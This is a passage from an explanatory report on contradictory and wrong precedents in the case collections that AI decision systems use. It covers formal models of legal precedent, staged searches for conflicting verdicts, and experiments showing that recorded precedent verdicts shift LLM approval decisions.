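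A precedent also gives no support if its reason is missing from the new case. In one of Canavotto's examples, a man who spent only one month abroad wants to move his tax residence there. A woman won after an equally short stay because she had a permanent job in the new country. He has no such job, so he can't rely on her case. In another precedent, a one-month stay outweighed a job, a bank account and a car abroad. The man has only the bank account and the car, so he must lose.

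The check is also practical. Applying the definition directly would require comparing every possible reason for one verdict with every possible reason for the other, or about a trillion pairs with 20 factors on each side. Canavotto's method requires at most one comparison for each precedent with the opposite verdict and two for each with the same verdict, so 1,000 precedents require at most 2,000 comparisons.

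When either verdict is permissible but each contradicts some precedent, Canavotto suggests preferring the one with fewer precedents against it and at least as many for it. This is reasonable if the precedents are independent judgments. It is much less convincing if a single model produced most of them, because one tendency of that model would then be counted many times. The revised rule also does not check whether a precedent was correct, so a wrong verdict can still support new ones.

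### Settling conflicts by rank and date

Courts can also deal with contradictory precedents by deciding which has more authority. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) illustrates the problem with two trade-secret cases. In both, the product could be reverse-engineered and the plaintiff had taken security measures. The plaintiff won the first case despite having disclosed the secret to outsiders, and the defendant won the second despite having obtained the secret by deception. In a third case with the same shared facts, the plaintiff has disclosed the secret and the defendant has used deception. This case is at least as strong for the plaintiff as the first and at least as strong for the defendant as the second, so the facts alone don't settle it.

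*When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) formalises a rule that some common-law courts use. A court first sets aside precedents that do not bind it, such as those of lower courts, and precedents overruled by a court with the power to do so. It may also set aside its own earlier decisions if it made them in ignorance of a binding precedent. Among the precedents that remain, it follows the most recent decision of the highest court.

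In the main example, the Court of Appeal, unaware of a Supreme Court precedent, decides a case for the plaintiff. It later decides a similar case for the defendant. The High Court then faces a third case to which both decisions apply. As a lower court, it cannot disregard the mistaken decision, but it can follow the later one, so the defendant wins.

This rule provably gives a single answer if at least one binding precedent remains and no two of the highest court's decisions are simultaneous. Decisions from the same day or week count as simultaneous, because judges may not have had time to read each other's reasons. If two such decisions conflict, the rule leaves the question open.

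Court rank and date can also favour different rulings. *XAI-LAW* (2026), a tool that models Italian criminal law, reports contradictory rulings on whether neck pain counts as an illness, which decides whether causing it is the crime of personal injury. A higher court held in 2008 that it does, but a court in Bari held in 2022 that it does not. *XAI-LAW* uses separate principles that favour higher courts and newer rulings, but has no rule for resolving a conflict between them, so it marks the pair as a contradiction. The rule that Di Florio and colleagues formalise would choose the 2008 ruling, because it considers rank before date.

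A developer could rank the verdicts in an AI system's case collection in this way, for example by letting a policy team's decision override a contract worker's. Ranking verdicts by date needs more care. Di Florio and colleagues justify following newer decisions by saying that political, economic or social changes may alter a court's approach. That makes sense when the later decision-maker knew about the earlier verdict and meant to depart from it. But if two raters judged similar cases without seeing each other's work, or if one model gave different verdicts by chance, there is no reason to prefer the newer verdict. The developer should then send both cases back to someone who can compare them.

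## Finding conflicts in case collections written in ordinary language

The formal test for contradictory precedents requires a list of factors for each case, but most case collections are written in prose. A shop's refund decisions are recorded in emails and staff notes, and a moderation team's records are labeled posts. Finding contradictions in these collections requires comparing texts in pairs, and there are far too many pairs to read.

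A collection of 10,000 cases contains 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 pairs, or about 50 million. Only pairs with opposite verdicts can conflict, which still leaves 25 million if the verdicts split evenly. A language model that took one second per pair would need about 290 days. Running many copies at once would save time, but a model that wrongly flagged one pair in 100 would still produce 250,000 false alarms. A practical search therefore works in stages, using methods that need little computation to discard most pairs before a model or a person looks at any.

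### A search in four stages

**Duplicates.** A program looks for identical texts with opposite verdicts, then searches again after removing formatting differences. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Malicious SkillBench* when they merged public collections of "skills", packages of instructions and code that people install in AI agents. They found 34 texts that one source labelled malicious and another harmless, and set them all aside for audit. The published counts imply that only three of the 34 had a harmless label backed by reasonably good evidence. The other harmless labels were based on weaker evidence, such as an automated scan that had found nothing.

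**Retrieval.** An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If a program takes each of 10,000 cases and keeps the 20 most similar cases with the opposite verdict, at most 200,000 pairs remain.

**Judgment by a model.** A language model reads both cases in each remaining pair and decides whether the verdicts conflict. Models flag too many conflicts at this stage. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro look for contradictions within ten privacy policies. The models flagged 120, and the researchers confirmed 18. An exact definition of a contradiction raised the share of correct flags from 9.1% to 26.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 17.1% to 25.0% for Gemini. Fifteen of the 18 were each found by only one of the four combinations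 of model and prompt, so a single run can miss many contradictions.

**Review by people.** People check the pairs that the model flagged. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* that people are generally good at verifying a suspected contradiction but slow at finding one. Their tool flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts as possibly contradicting something elsewhere in the encyclopedia, and people confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample. The true rate is probably higher because the tool can miss contradictions. Eight experienced editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with the tool than with search engines and chatbots. To build a later dataset, Semnani and colleagues showed reviewers arguments for and against each suspected contradiction, which would also suit reviewers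 of conflicting verdicts.

### How CaseFacts found overruled decisions

In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) ran such a search on US Supreme Court decisions. They were building a test of whether AI systems can check everyday claims about the law, so they needed to know which claims later rulings had overturned.

The researchers started with expert summaries of 3,299 cases from Oyez, an online archive. One language model turned the summaries into 10,471 short, plain statements of what the law allows, without names or dates. Another model removed statements that the summaries did not support and statements that contradicted or repeated another from the same case. This left 7,583 claims, which form about 29 million pairs. The researchers put the number at over 25 million and considered it infeasible to compare them all.

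The researchers first tried a small standard classifier trained to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. They judged its predictions unusable, though they give no error rate. A likely reason for the failure is that legal claims can look opposed without conflicting. For example, "Police need a warrant to search a home" and "police may enter a home without a warrant in an emergency" are a rule and its exception.

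They then measured the similarity of every pair of claims on a scale where 1 means the closest match. They drew 1,000 pairs from each band of similarity (0.2 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.4 and so on) and had a language model check each pair for contradictions, using the summaries of both cases. About 95% of the contradictions it found were in pairs with a similarity between 0.70 and 0.95. That range contained 199,203 pairs, less than 1% of the total. The model checked all of them and flagged 1,946 as contradictions.

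The 95% figure does not mean that the search found 95% of the contradictions, because the researchers took equal samples from each band and apparently did not adjust for the number of pairs in it. The low bands contain far more pairs. About 28.5 million pairs lay outside the chosen range, and if one in 10,000 of those conflicted, the search would have missed about 2,850 contradictions, more than it found. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 pairs would usually contain no contradictions. Putta and colleagues accept that their method misses some overrulings but expect the number to be small.

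To settle which claim was out of date, the researchers gave the model the dates of both rulings and asked whether the later case had overruled the earlier one. They told it to prefer a reading in which both claims were true, since real overrulings are rare. They labelled the older claim as overruled only if the model found an overruling and Oyez recorded a suitable outcome for the later case, such as "reversed" or "remanded". The finished dataset has 6,294 claims, 500 of them overruled.

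The check on outcomes may miss real overrulings, because "reversed" describes what the Supreme Court did to a lower court's judgment, not to its own precedents. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the Court overruled two of its earlier decisions while affirming the lower court, so this check would probably have rejected the case.

Two annotators reviewed 638 claims and approved about 90% of them, but they approved only 44 of the 59 overruled claims (75%). On the 100 claims that both reviewed, their kappa was 0.64. An attorney checked 50 claims and found no problems.

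The researchers also ran the judging model on every pair of claims in the 500-claim test set and report 95.5% accuracy, assuming that no pair conflicted. This figure does not measure missed conflicts, since a model that never flagged anything would have scored 100%. It may also overstate false alarms, because 177 of the claims were deliberately false and some may have contradicted true ones.

### Similar wording and relevant similarity

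Retrieval works best when analogous cases are worded similarly, but often they aren't. Cases that should be decided differently can also have similar wording. Suppose a shop refunds defective goods for 30 days after purchase, and its records include "customer returned a defective kettle after 29 days" and "customer returned a defective kettle after 31 days". The texts are almost identical, but only the first customer should get a refund.

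Another customer writes that the zip on her new coat split the first time she wore it and she brought it back that weekend. Her message shares almost no words with the record of the kettle returned after 29 days, but both cases involve a defective item returned on time, so both customers should get refunds.

The two kettles cause little trouble, since the model or a reviewer can notice the dates. The coat is a bigger problem because, if the shop refused that refund, the search may never pair the coat case with the kettle case, and then the later stages can't catch the contradiction. *CaseFacts* partly avoided this problem by comparing general statements of law instead of the stories behind them. A shop could do the same by having a model reduce each record to its relevant facts before the search.

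### Extracting factors with language models

A model could also mark the factors in each case so that the shop can run the formal test. The kettle and the coat would then match because both records would contain "defective" and "within the time limit".

In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) studied 26 trade-secret law factors using short passages written by language models. Two passages with the factor "no security measures" show how much the wording can vary. In one, a biotech company keeps its specifications on an open shared drive. In the other, a plaintiff complains that its pricing steps were copied, but it did not limit which employees could view them.

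The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three small open models. For every factor, the classifiers almost always ranked passages with the factor above passages without it. But a program that used only words and pairs of words did nearly as well, so the models may have been responding to wording typical of each factor. The passages were also two to four sentences long and nearly all about a single factor, while real judgments contain many factors and disputed facts.

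Two studies of real judgments suggest that models record what a court decided more reliably than what it relied on, and the formal test needs both. *The Judge Variable* (2025) had a model record whether appeal courts gave fathers custody. Its F1 score was 0.91 to 0.95 over four runs, against 0.91 for a human annotator. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model picked out the citations that mattered to each issue in a judgment. Its F1 score was only about 0.74, while two human annotators matched each other at 0.97. Most of the model's wrong choices were citations that appeared in the judgment but had no bearing on the issue.

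Drawing up the list of factors is harder still. In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024) had models draw up lists from court opinions on whether police had reasonable suspicion to detain a driver for drug trafficking. They scored each list by how well its factors predicted the courts' conclusions, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An expert's list scored 0.56 and 0.66 with two prediction methods when the expert marked the factors in the opinions, and 0.52 and 0.61 when Llama 3 70B marked them. Lists that models drew up and refined without human help scored at most 0.36. These figures are rough because there were only about 35 test cases and the models are old.

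Small errors also add up over a long list. If a model marks each of 26 factors correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it marks every factor correctly in 59% of cases, and in both cases of a pair 35% of the time. One wrong mark can create a false conflict or hide a real one. It is therefore safer to use the extracted factors to choose pairs for review and have a person check the marks on any pair that seems to conflict.

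### Simulated judges

An evaluator can also compare groups of decision-makers without matching any cases. In *Equality before the Law*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) proposed the Legal Inconsistency Coefficient, partly because it is hard to define which cases are alike. In their example, Alice stole a phone worth 4,000 yuan in a snack bar and got six months in prison. Bob, who was working in a restaurant, stole a phone of the same value from a diner's jacket and got nine months. They present these sentences as inconsistent, but the cases may not be alike, since a court might consider it worse to steal from a customer.

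Ideally, judges from every region would sentence the same set of defendants. Since that is unrealistic, Wang and colleagues train a model on each region's past decisions and use it as a simulated judge:

1. Divide the decisions into K groups of equal size, for example by region.
2. Train one model per group to predict the prison term from the facts.
3. Have all K models sentence the same set of cases, which none of them saw in training.
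4. Put the predictions on a common scale by subtracting the average real sentence and dividing by the standard deviation of real sentences.
5. Calculate the standard deviation of the K predictions for each case, and average it over all the cases.

If real sentences for a crime have a standard deviation of ten months, a coefficient of 0.4 means the simulated judges typically differ from their own average by about four months.

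The researchers applied this to Chinese criminal cases from seven regions. For five crimes, they also randomly split a single region's decisions into seven groups.

| Crime | Seven regions | One region, split at random | Male and female defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.457 | 0.371 | 0.216 |
| Drug trafficking | 0.487 | 0.304 | 0.182 |
| Traffic offences | 0.553 | 0.127 | 0.251 |
| Theft | 0.376 | 0.262 | 0.220 |
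| Picking quarrels and provoking trouble | 0.698 | 0.145 | 0.351 |

The groups in the random split differ only by chance, so its figure is the noise floor. For traffic offences, the regional figure is more than four times the noise floor, which is good evidence that regions sentence differently. For fraud, the noise floor is about four-fifths of the regional figure, so the evidence is much weaker.

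Wang and colleagues conclude that sentences vary much less with the defendant's sex than with the region. This is probably right, but the table exaggerates the difference, because the standard deviation of two predictions tends to be about a third smaller than that of seven even if the underlying variation is the same. Across the nine crimes tested, the figures for sex are 37% to 60% of the regional ones, while equal variation would produce roughly 64%. They also didn't test a random split into two groups for comparison, so it isn't clear that sex had any effect.

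They also found that sentences for more serious crimes were generally more consistent. However, the coefficient divides by the spread of real sentences, which is usually narrow for minor crimes, so a regional difference of one month counts for more for those crimes.

The coefficient also depends on the simulated judges. On the same theft cases, it ranged from 0.298 to 0.376 across four types of model. With one type, it fell from 0.376 to 0.056 when the regional models shared a component trained on every region's decisions. The courts' sentences had not changed, so coefficients are comparable only when the simulated judges use the same type of model and training. An evaluator can use a high coefficient to decide where to start looking, but it doesn't identify any pair of conflicting cases.

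### The decision rules of 21 magistrates

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) modelled individual judges with rules that people can read. They studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, who either released defendants on a promise to return or required a financial guarantee. They described each magistrate's decisions with small decision trees, short series of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and earlier warrants, and kept every tree that predicted the decisions about as well as the best one.

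About 18% of the decisions did not fit any of these trees. The researchers read the records of 100 of these decisions and traced every mismatch to errors on forms, missing information about charges elsewhere, or details that the database left out. This explanation is not conclusive, because they did not read a comparable sample of decisions that did fit. Those records may have contained just as many errors and missing details.

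After removing the 18%, the researchers found that small trees matched at least 85% of the decisions of 17 magistrates. The match was this close partly because they had removed the decisions that fitted worst.

The trees also differed between magistrates. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees for two magistrates led to different decisions 94% of the time. To compare real decisions, the researchers paired each case with two similar ones, one decided by the same magistrate and one by another. The decisions were the same in 76% of pairs from the same magistrate and about 55% of pairs from different magistrates.

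The 76% is probably too high, again because of the removed cases. Manchanda and colleagues describe the 55% as close to random guessing, but how often random decisions would match depends on how often magistrates release people. If each magistrate released defendants at random at the overall rate of 17.5%, two decisions would match 71% of the time. The gap between 76% and 55% is better evidence than either figure alone that magistrates follow different rules.

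Anyone who maintains a case collection should record who decided each case. If most conflicts are between the same two raters, those raters probably apply different rules, and settling on one rule will resolve more conflicts than correcting pairs of cases one at a time.

### Estimating missed conflicts

An evaluator can estimate how many conflicts a search misses by planting some. She picks 100 cases, writes an analogous case for each, gives it the opposite verdict, and adds it to a copy of the collection. She then runs the whole search without telling the reviewers which cases she added.

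Suppose retrieval brings together 70 of the 100 planted pairs, the model flags 63 of those, and reviewers confirm 60. The search finds 60% of planted conflicts, and most of the losses occur at retrieval, so that is the stage to improve. If the search also finds 90 real conflicts, the estimated total is

90 / 0.60 = 150,

which means that about 60 are still hidden. With 100 planted pairs, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 50% to 69%, so the total could be anywhere from 130 to 180.

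This estimate assumes that planted conflicts are as hard to find as real ones. If the evaluator only rewords existing cases, retrieval will find the planted conflicts easily and the estimate will be too low. She should include conflicting pairs as different as the kettle and the coat, and report the detection rate for them separately. She should also plant pairs with a good reason for different verdicts, such as returns after 29 and 31 days, to measure false alarms.

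Wang and colleagues tested their coefficient in a similar way. They gave each group the same cases but altered the sentences by known amounts. The coefficient had correlations above 0.94 with the size of the alterations. It was above zero even when they altered nothing, which is another reason to measure a noise floor.

### Sorting and repairing conflicts

Once reviewers have confirmed that two verdicts appear to conflict, they need to find out why, because the remedy depends on the cause.

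| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A clerk recorded a refusal as an approval | Correct the record and look for the same mistake elsewhere |
| Changed policy | The shop cut its return period from 60 days to 30 | Keep both cases, add dates and mark the older one as superseded |
| Justified exception | One customer had already claimed ten refunds that year, but the record left this out | Add the missing fact to the record and to the list of relevant features |
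| Real contradiction | Two customers returned defective goods on time, and only one got a refund | Have someone with authority choose a verdict, give a reason and change the other |

Errors can be easy to spot once someone reads the original record. In one of the Texas cases, the magistrate's written comments opposed release on a promise to return, but the database recorded that the defendant had been released that way. The form had boxes ticked for two incompatible kinds of bond.

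Reviewers can't tell from dates alone whether an old verdict was wrong or the policy changed later. As *LegalBench* (2023) explains, when a court overrules a decision, either the earlier court got the law wrong or the later one wants to change it. If a shop's old verdict was wrong when it was made, the shop may still owe the customer a refund, but if the policy changed later, the verdict was correct at the time. Reviewers should look for a record of the change before marking a case as superseded.

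Exceptions that come with a justification need the most scepticism. In Texas, a magistrate released one defendant accused of family assault but not another on a charge of the same class, and explained that the second assault was more severe. A reviewer can test an explanation like this by searching for other cases with the same feature. If the feature made no difference to those verdicts, the explanation is probably an excuse.

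When two cases really contradict each other, the maintainers should keep both out of the set that guides the AI system until they have chosen a verdict, because the system might otherwise copy the wrong verdict. Changing a verdict can create new conflicts, so they should then compare the corrected case with similar cases again.

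## How wrong or conflicting precedents affect new verdicts

A wrong verdict in a case collection does the most damage when a system uses it to decide new cases. Such a system usually retrieves the stored cases most similar to the new one, then either bases the verdict directly on them or gives them to a language model, which decides. The aim is to keep new verdicts consistent with past ones, but this can also repeat past mistakes.

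### Deciding by precedent instead of by rules

Precedents can convey standards that written rules leave vague. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested this with a procedure in three steps:

1. **Retrieval.** A program finds the 15 past cases whose text is most similar to the new case.
2. **Selection.** A person or a language model (GPT-4 Turbo) decides which of the 15 are similar enough in substance to count as precedents.
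3. **Decision.** The most common verdict among the selected precedents becomes the new verdict. If two verdicts tie, the precedent closest to the new case decides.

For comparison, Chen and Zhang also had people and the model decide cases using only written guidelines, in each of five groups. Three were Reddit communities (r/Coronavirus, r/Games and r/AmItheAsshole), where the question was whether to keep or remove a comment. The other two were people who had seen toxic posts online, divided by whether anyone had targeted them personally, and they rated the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5. In four of the groups, accuracy was higher with precedents than with guidelines alone, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points for people and by 20.8 to 32.9 points for the model. In r/AmItheAsshole, the gains of 3.3 points for people and 10.6 points for the model could be due to chance.

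The samples were small, and the human result for r/Coronavirus is based on only ten comments. After a correction for testing five groups, the model's four gains remain significant, but none of the human gains is clearly significant.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the community, either the moderators' decision on a comment or the group's average rating of a post. It doesn't measure whether similar cases get the same verdict. If moderators kept one of two equivalent comments and removed the other, a system would have to copy that inconsistency to be fully accurate.

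The gains also depended on making the precedents binding. In the four groups that had gained, people who saw the same retrieved cases but could choose any verdict did not do significantly better than with guidelines. In r/AmItheAsshole, they did better by 20 points. So precedents seem to have helped mainly by overriding people's own judgment. That is useful only if the precedents are right, which Chen and Zhang assume.

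### Settling disagreements by vote

When precedents conflict, the assistant follows the majority, and if the vote is tied, it follows the precedent most similar to the new request. Neither rule identifies which precedent is correct. For example, the two contradictory locked-phone precedents split the vote one to one on a request about a grandmother's phone, so the assistant follows the one with the closer wording. "Grandmother" is probably closer to "mother", so the assistant helps, but it may refuse a user who asks about her grandfather's phone. The tie-break has then turned one arbitrary difference into a general practice of treating male and female relatives differently.

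*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu that moderates posts entirely by vote. It retrieves 16 precedents and counts the verdict of each one that is similar enough to the new post. If none is, a person reviews the post. When the policy changes, moderators edit the recorded verdicts without changing the models. In a test on posts about hostility between men and women, a new policy changed the right verdict for 20% of posts. After the update, the system's average recall, the share of posts at each risk level that it identified correctly, fell only from 83.9% to 82.8%.

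Editing a recorded verdict quickly changes new verdicts, but so does entering a wrong one. Lu and colleagues warn that many near-identical cases can dominate the vote and magnify an error they share. Suppose a new post retrieves five precedents, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. If the five are near-copies that one moderator judged the same way, the majority is wrong 10% of the time.

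### Changing recorded verdicts and facts separately

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested whether a language model ignores a wrong precedent when it also sees the written policy. One researcher paraphrased nine public policies, including Steam's refund rules and Apple's warranty, and wrote 310 requests under them. The team kept the 65 borderline requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in one, two or three of four tries.

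For each request, the same researcher wrote six near-copies that changed between one and five details. The researcher judged that, under the policy, three should be approved and three denied. DeepSeek then decided the original request with either the approvable three or the deniable three shown as precedents. The precedents were all marked approved, all marked denied, or shown without verdicts. The request and the policy stayed the same throughout. With six runs per request, each combination of precedents and markings produced 390 decisions.

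| Verdict recorded on all three precedents | New requests approved, approvable precedents | New requests approved, deniable precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

To find the effect of the recorded verdicts, compare the top and bottom rows. Changing "denied" to "approved" raised approval by 44.1 − 5.6 = 38.5 points next to approvable precedents and by 73.6 − 28.7 = 44.9 points next to deniable ones. The average is

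(38.5 + 44.9) / 2 = 41.7 points.

The middle row shows the effect of the precedents' facts alone, because those precedents had no verdicts. Precedents that deserved approval made DeepSeek less likely to approve the new request. Its approval rate was 33.1% next to approvable precedents and 59.2% next to deniable ones, a difference of −26.1 points (−26.2 from unrounded rates).

GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern, with effects of 32.7 points for recorded verdicts and −21.0 for facts. On a second set of policies, from six invented organisations, recorded verdicts moved approval by 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5. When DeepSeek reasoned before answering, the effect was 37.5 points, compared with 55.1 in a paired run without reasoning. But reasoning cut DeepSeek's approval rate when it saw no precedents from 54.4% to 25.0%, which may explain part of the drop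 in the effect.

In one of the Steam requests, a customer wants a refund for a game she bought nine days earlier and has played for three hours. An update removed the online co-op mode that the store had advertised. The policy guarantees a refund if the customer asks within 14 days of purchase and has played for less than two hours, and it leaves other requests to discretion. Without precedents, DeepSeek approved this request in one of six runs.

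The three precedents that could be denied involved in-game currency that the policy excludes from refunds, an account that had lost its refund rights because of a ban, and a game that the customer had owned for 200 days and played for 120 hours. When all three were recorded as denied, DeepSeek approved the new request in none of six runs. When all three were recorded as approved, it approved the request in all six runs, even though two of those recorded approvals plainly broke rules in the prompt. One of its explanations cited "similar past cases".

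### Why wrong precedents have more influence than right ones

The table also shows that the two effects partly cancel when the recorded verdicts are correct and reinforce each other when the verdicts are wrong. Replacing three correctly denied precedents with three correctly approved ones raises the approval rate by 15.4 points, from 28.7% to 44.1%. Replacing three wrongly denied precedents with three wrongly approved ones raises it by 68.0 points, from 5.6% to 73.6%, which is more than four times as much.

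A developer who tests a system only with correct precedents would badly underestimate the harm that wrong precedents can cause. A better test would be to reverse the recorded verdicts on a sample of real precedents and count how many new verdicts change.

DeepSeek approved fewer requests overall when it was shown correctly approved precedents (44.1%) than when it was shown none (55.1%). A shop that showed the model only correctly approved refunds could therefore make it stricter on borderline requests like these.

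### Whether the precedents' facts improve the verdict

The drop in approval could be an improvement. If the near-copies qualify for approval because the customers played for less than two hours, the comparison might help the model detect that the new customer played for three. In that case, approvals should drop mainly among requests that deserve denial.

Three people judged 40 of the requests from the policy alone and then reached a consensus. They would approve 19 and deny 20, and they found too little information to decide one. Approvable facts lowered DeepSeek's approval by 24.6 points on the requests the people would approve and by 23.3 points on those they would deny. The difference between the two drops is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −25 to 24 points. But the drop on requests the people would approve has a 95% interval from 10.5 to 40.4 points, so the facts did move some verdicts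 away from the human answer.

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. In *discriminative inference*, the model works out what the new request lacks compared with the approvable precedents and counts that against the request, even if the policy doesn't make the missing feature decisive. In *contrast bias*, strong cases lead the model to apply a higher standard to the new request, much as an examiner might mark down an average essay after reading three excellent ones.

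Approvable precedents might lower approval of a new request because of contrast bias or because they reveal something the request lacks. Precedents that qualify under an unrelated rule could distinguish these explanations. They reveal nothing the request lacks, so only contrast bias predicts that they would lower approval. When the researchers paired each request with another request's precedents, only four of the 65 requests received such a set, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

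Under both explanations, deniable precedents should also raise approval. Compared with a search that returned no cases, deniable precedents raised approval by 6.7 points, which could be chance, while approvable ones lowered it by 22.3 points. Neither explanation obviously accounts for this imbalance.

If the model is inferring what a request lacks by comparing it with precedents, recording which rule decided each precedent might help it determine whether the difference matters. That information probably wouldn't help much if strong precedents instead lead the model to apply a stricter standard.

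### Less similar precedents

Near-copies are an extreme kind of precedent. When DeepSeek was instead given precedents written for a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded verdicts fell from 42.7 points to 9.0, with an interval that just reaches zero. The effect of the facts shrank less, from −29.0 points to −22.3. The lower similarity may not fully explain these changes, because the two sets of precedents also relied on different rules.

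Since the facts now had the larger effect, correct precedents may have made the opposite verdict more likely. The published averages imply that the approval rate was roughly 7 points lower after correctly recorded approvals than after correctly recorded denials. Yao and colleagues don't report this comparison, so it has no confidence interval and could be due to chance. If the difference is real, showing a model accurate but only loosely similar precedents could make its verdicts less consistent with them.

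Earlier verdicts may affect new ones even when the items are unrelated. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models judge computer code, online comments or meals after a series of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts in the same conversation. The shift averaged about 5 points and was larger for items on which a model was already uncertain. Temkit describes this as a shift toward the earlier verdicts, but the reported average is negative, which under the paper's formula means a shift away from them, so the direction needs confirming. Either way, a system can avoid the problem by starting a new conversation for each case.

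### Cases that are not borderline

Recorded verdicts seem to matter less when the case is clear. Using precedents from other requests, Yao and colleagues found an effect of 11.5 points on the 65 borderline requests and 4.0 points on 72 others. The smaller effect was not quite significant (p = 0.0504). On requests that DeepSeek always denied when it saw no precedents, the effect was −0.3 points.

This doesn't show that clear cases are safe, because the researchers never tested them with near-copies, which had over four times the effect on borderline requests. Luna's results give some reason for concern. On the 45 requests where Luna gave the same verdict in all six runs without precedents, the verdicts recorded on near-copies still moved its approval rate by 27.2 points. However, six matching verdicts don't rule out that some of those requests were borderline for Luna too.

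The researchers also tested 24 cases whose answers could be computed, such as whether a return fell within 14 days. DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time without precedents, 93.8% with correct ones and 81.2% with precedents whose verdicts had been reversed. Correct precedents may have helped, and reversed ones did not visibly lower accuracy, but even the difference in accuracy between correct and reversed precedents could be due to chance.

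### Precedents from a real stream of requests

The main experiments do not test precedents that a system retrieves naturally. The researchers chose every precedent, and the three in each set always had the same recorded verdict. A search of real records might return two approvals and a denial, or three cases with little in common. Near-copies do occur in practice, though. For example, an update that removed a game's co-op mode could bring in hundreds of almost identical complaints.

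Majumdar and colleagues studied moderation on Bluesky by showing models real precedents, with ten examples of each kind of violation and ten safe posts. When the example violations were those most similar to the new post, the models flagged too many posts, often as rude, and did worse than when the examples were typical of each violation.

The choice of examples may explain this. The program selected violations for their similarity to the new post but did not do the same for safe posts. A harmless joke could therefore appear next to several similar jokes that Bluesky had labelled and none that it had left unlabelled. A fairer search would retrieve the most similar violations and the most similar safe posts. Some precedents were probably also wrong, because human annotators judged about 16% of a sample of Bluesky's labelled posts safe.

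### Rechecking stored verdicts

One possible repair is to check each stored verdict before using it. Yao and colleagues had a model decide every retrieved case again from its facts alone, then showed the new verdict in place of the stored one. They tested this on 34 borderline requests under the invented policies, after reversing up to half of the verdicts in a store of 468 cases. A keyword search retrieved three cases for each request, but 96 of the 102 retrieved cases were near-copies of the request, so this wasn't natural retrieval either.

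DeepSeek or Claude Haiku 5.5 did the rechecking. In the full version, the checker decided each case in a separate call. In the selective version, it screened all three cases together, then examined in more detail any that it was unsure of or that closely matched the new request.

The researchers had planned to reduce the influence of wrong verdicts by at least 70% when a random quarter of the store was wrong. All four combinations of checker and method fell short, reducing that influence by 31% to 50%, and every interval included zero.

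The planned measure was how far new verdicts moved toward any errors in the verdicts shown. They moved 15.7 points with the stored verdicts and 7.8 to 10.8 points with rechecked ones. The shift with rechecked verdicts came entirely from the checkers' own mistakes, which occur even with a perfect store. When every stored verdict was correct, new verdicts made after rechecking differed from those made with the stored verdicts 21.6% to 30.4% of the time. Only one of the four combinations clearly exceeded the 14.7% noise floor.

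In an analysis outside the original plan, the researchers counted only movement toward the store's errors. They tested random errors and errors concentrated in the cases that the search ranked highest.

| What DeepSeek saw, with a quarter of the store wrong | Movement, random errors | Movement, errors in top-ranked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stored verdicts | 18.3 points | 40.2 points |
| Stored verdicts and an instruction to work them out again | 10.8 | 39.2 |
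| Rechecked verdicts, four versions | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |
| Facts without verdicts | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| No precedents | 7.8 | 18.6 |

By this measure, rechecking removed most of the influence of errors in the store. Telling DeepSeek to work out the past verdicts itself hardly helped when the errors were in top-ranked cases. Taking the majority verdict from four runs didn't help, because a wrong precedent pushes every run in the same direction.

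The figures for "no precedents" are above zero because movement was measured from the verdicts DeepSeek gave when shown correct precedents. Those precedents also influenced its verdicts, so removing them caused movement too.

Discarding precedents altogether isn't clearly better. On 44 cases that the rules settle, DeepSeek was right 89.4% of the time without precedents and 94.7% with them, even though a quarter of the stored verdicts were wrong. The difference is only seven decisions out of 132, so it may be due to chance.

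Rechecking makes the most sense when the policy settles the answer. It is harder to defend for discretionary verdicts, where precedents are most useful, because the checker's judgment replaces that of someone with authority to decide. Instead, when the checker's verdict differs from the stored one, the system could stop using that precedent until a person has reviewed it.

### How one mistaken verdict spreads

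If a system stores its own verdicts as precedents, one mistake can produce others. Suppose a shop's model wrongly denies a refund, then denies the next similar request partly because of that precedent. When a third customer makes a similar request, the model retrieves two denials, which would outweigh a single correct approval. The second denial depended partly on the first, so the two are not independent judgments.

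A single earlier ruling sometimes decides new verdicts. Moderation API, a commercial service, offers a "casebook" that gives a message the same ruling as an identical earlier one, without review. If the earlier ruling was wrong, every copy of the message will get the wrong ruling until someone corrects it. When a message is only similar to earlier ones, the casebook applies a ruling if enough close cases agree, and otherwise sends the message to a person.

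*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how errors spread in AI agents that reuse their past work as examples, using tasks with known answers. A driving agent with 180 fixed, correct examples succeeded in 40.5% of tests. When it stored everything it did, it ended up with over ten times as many examples, but its success rate was 32.5%. When it stored only work that was close enough to the right answer, the rate was 50.9%.

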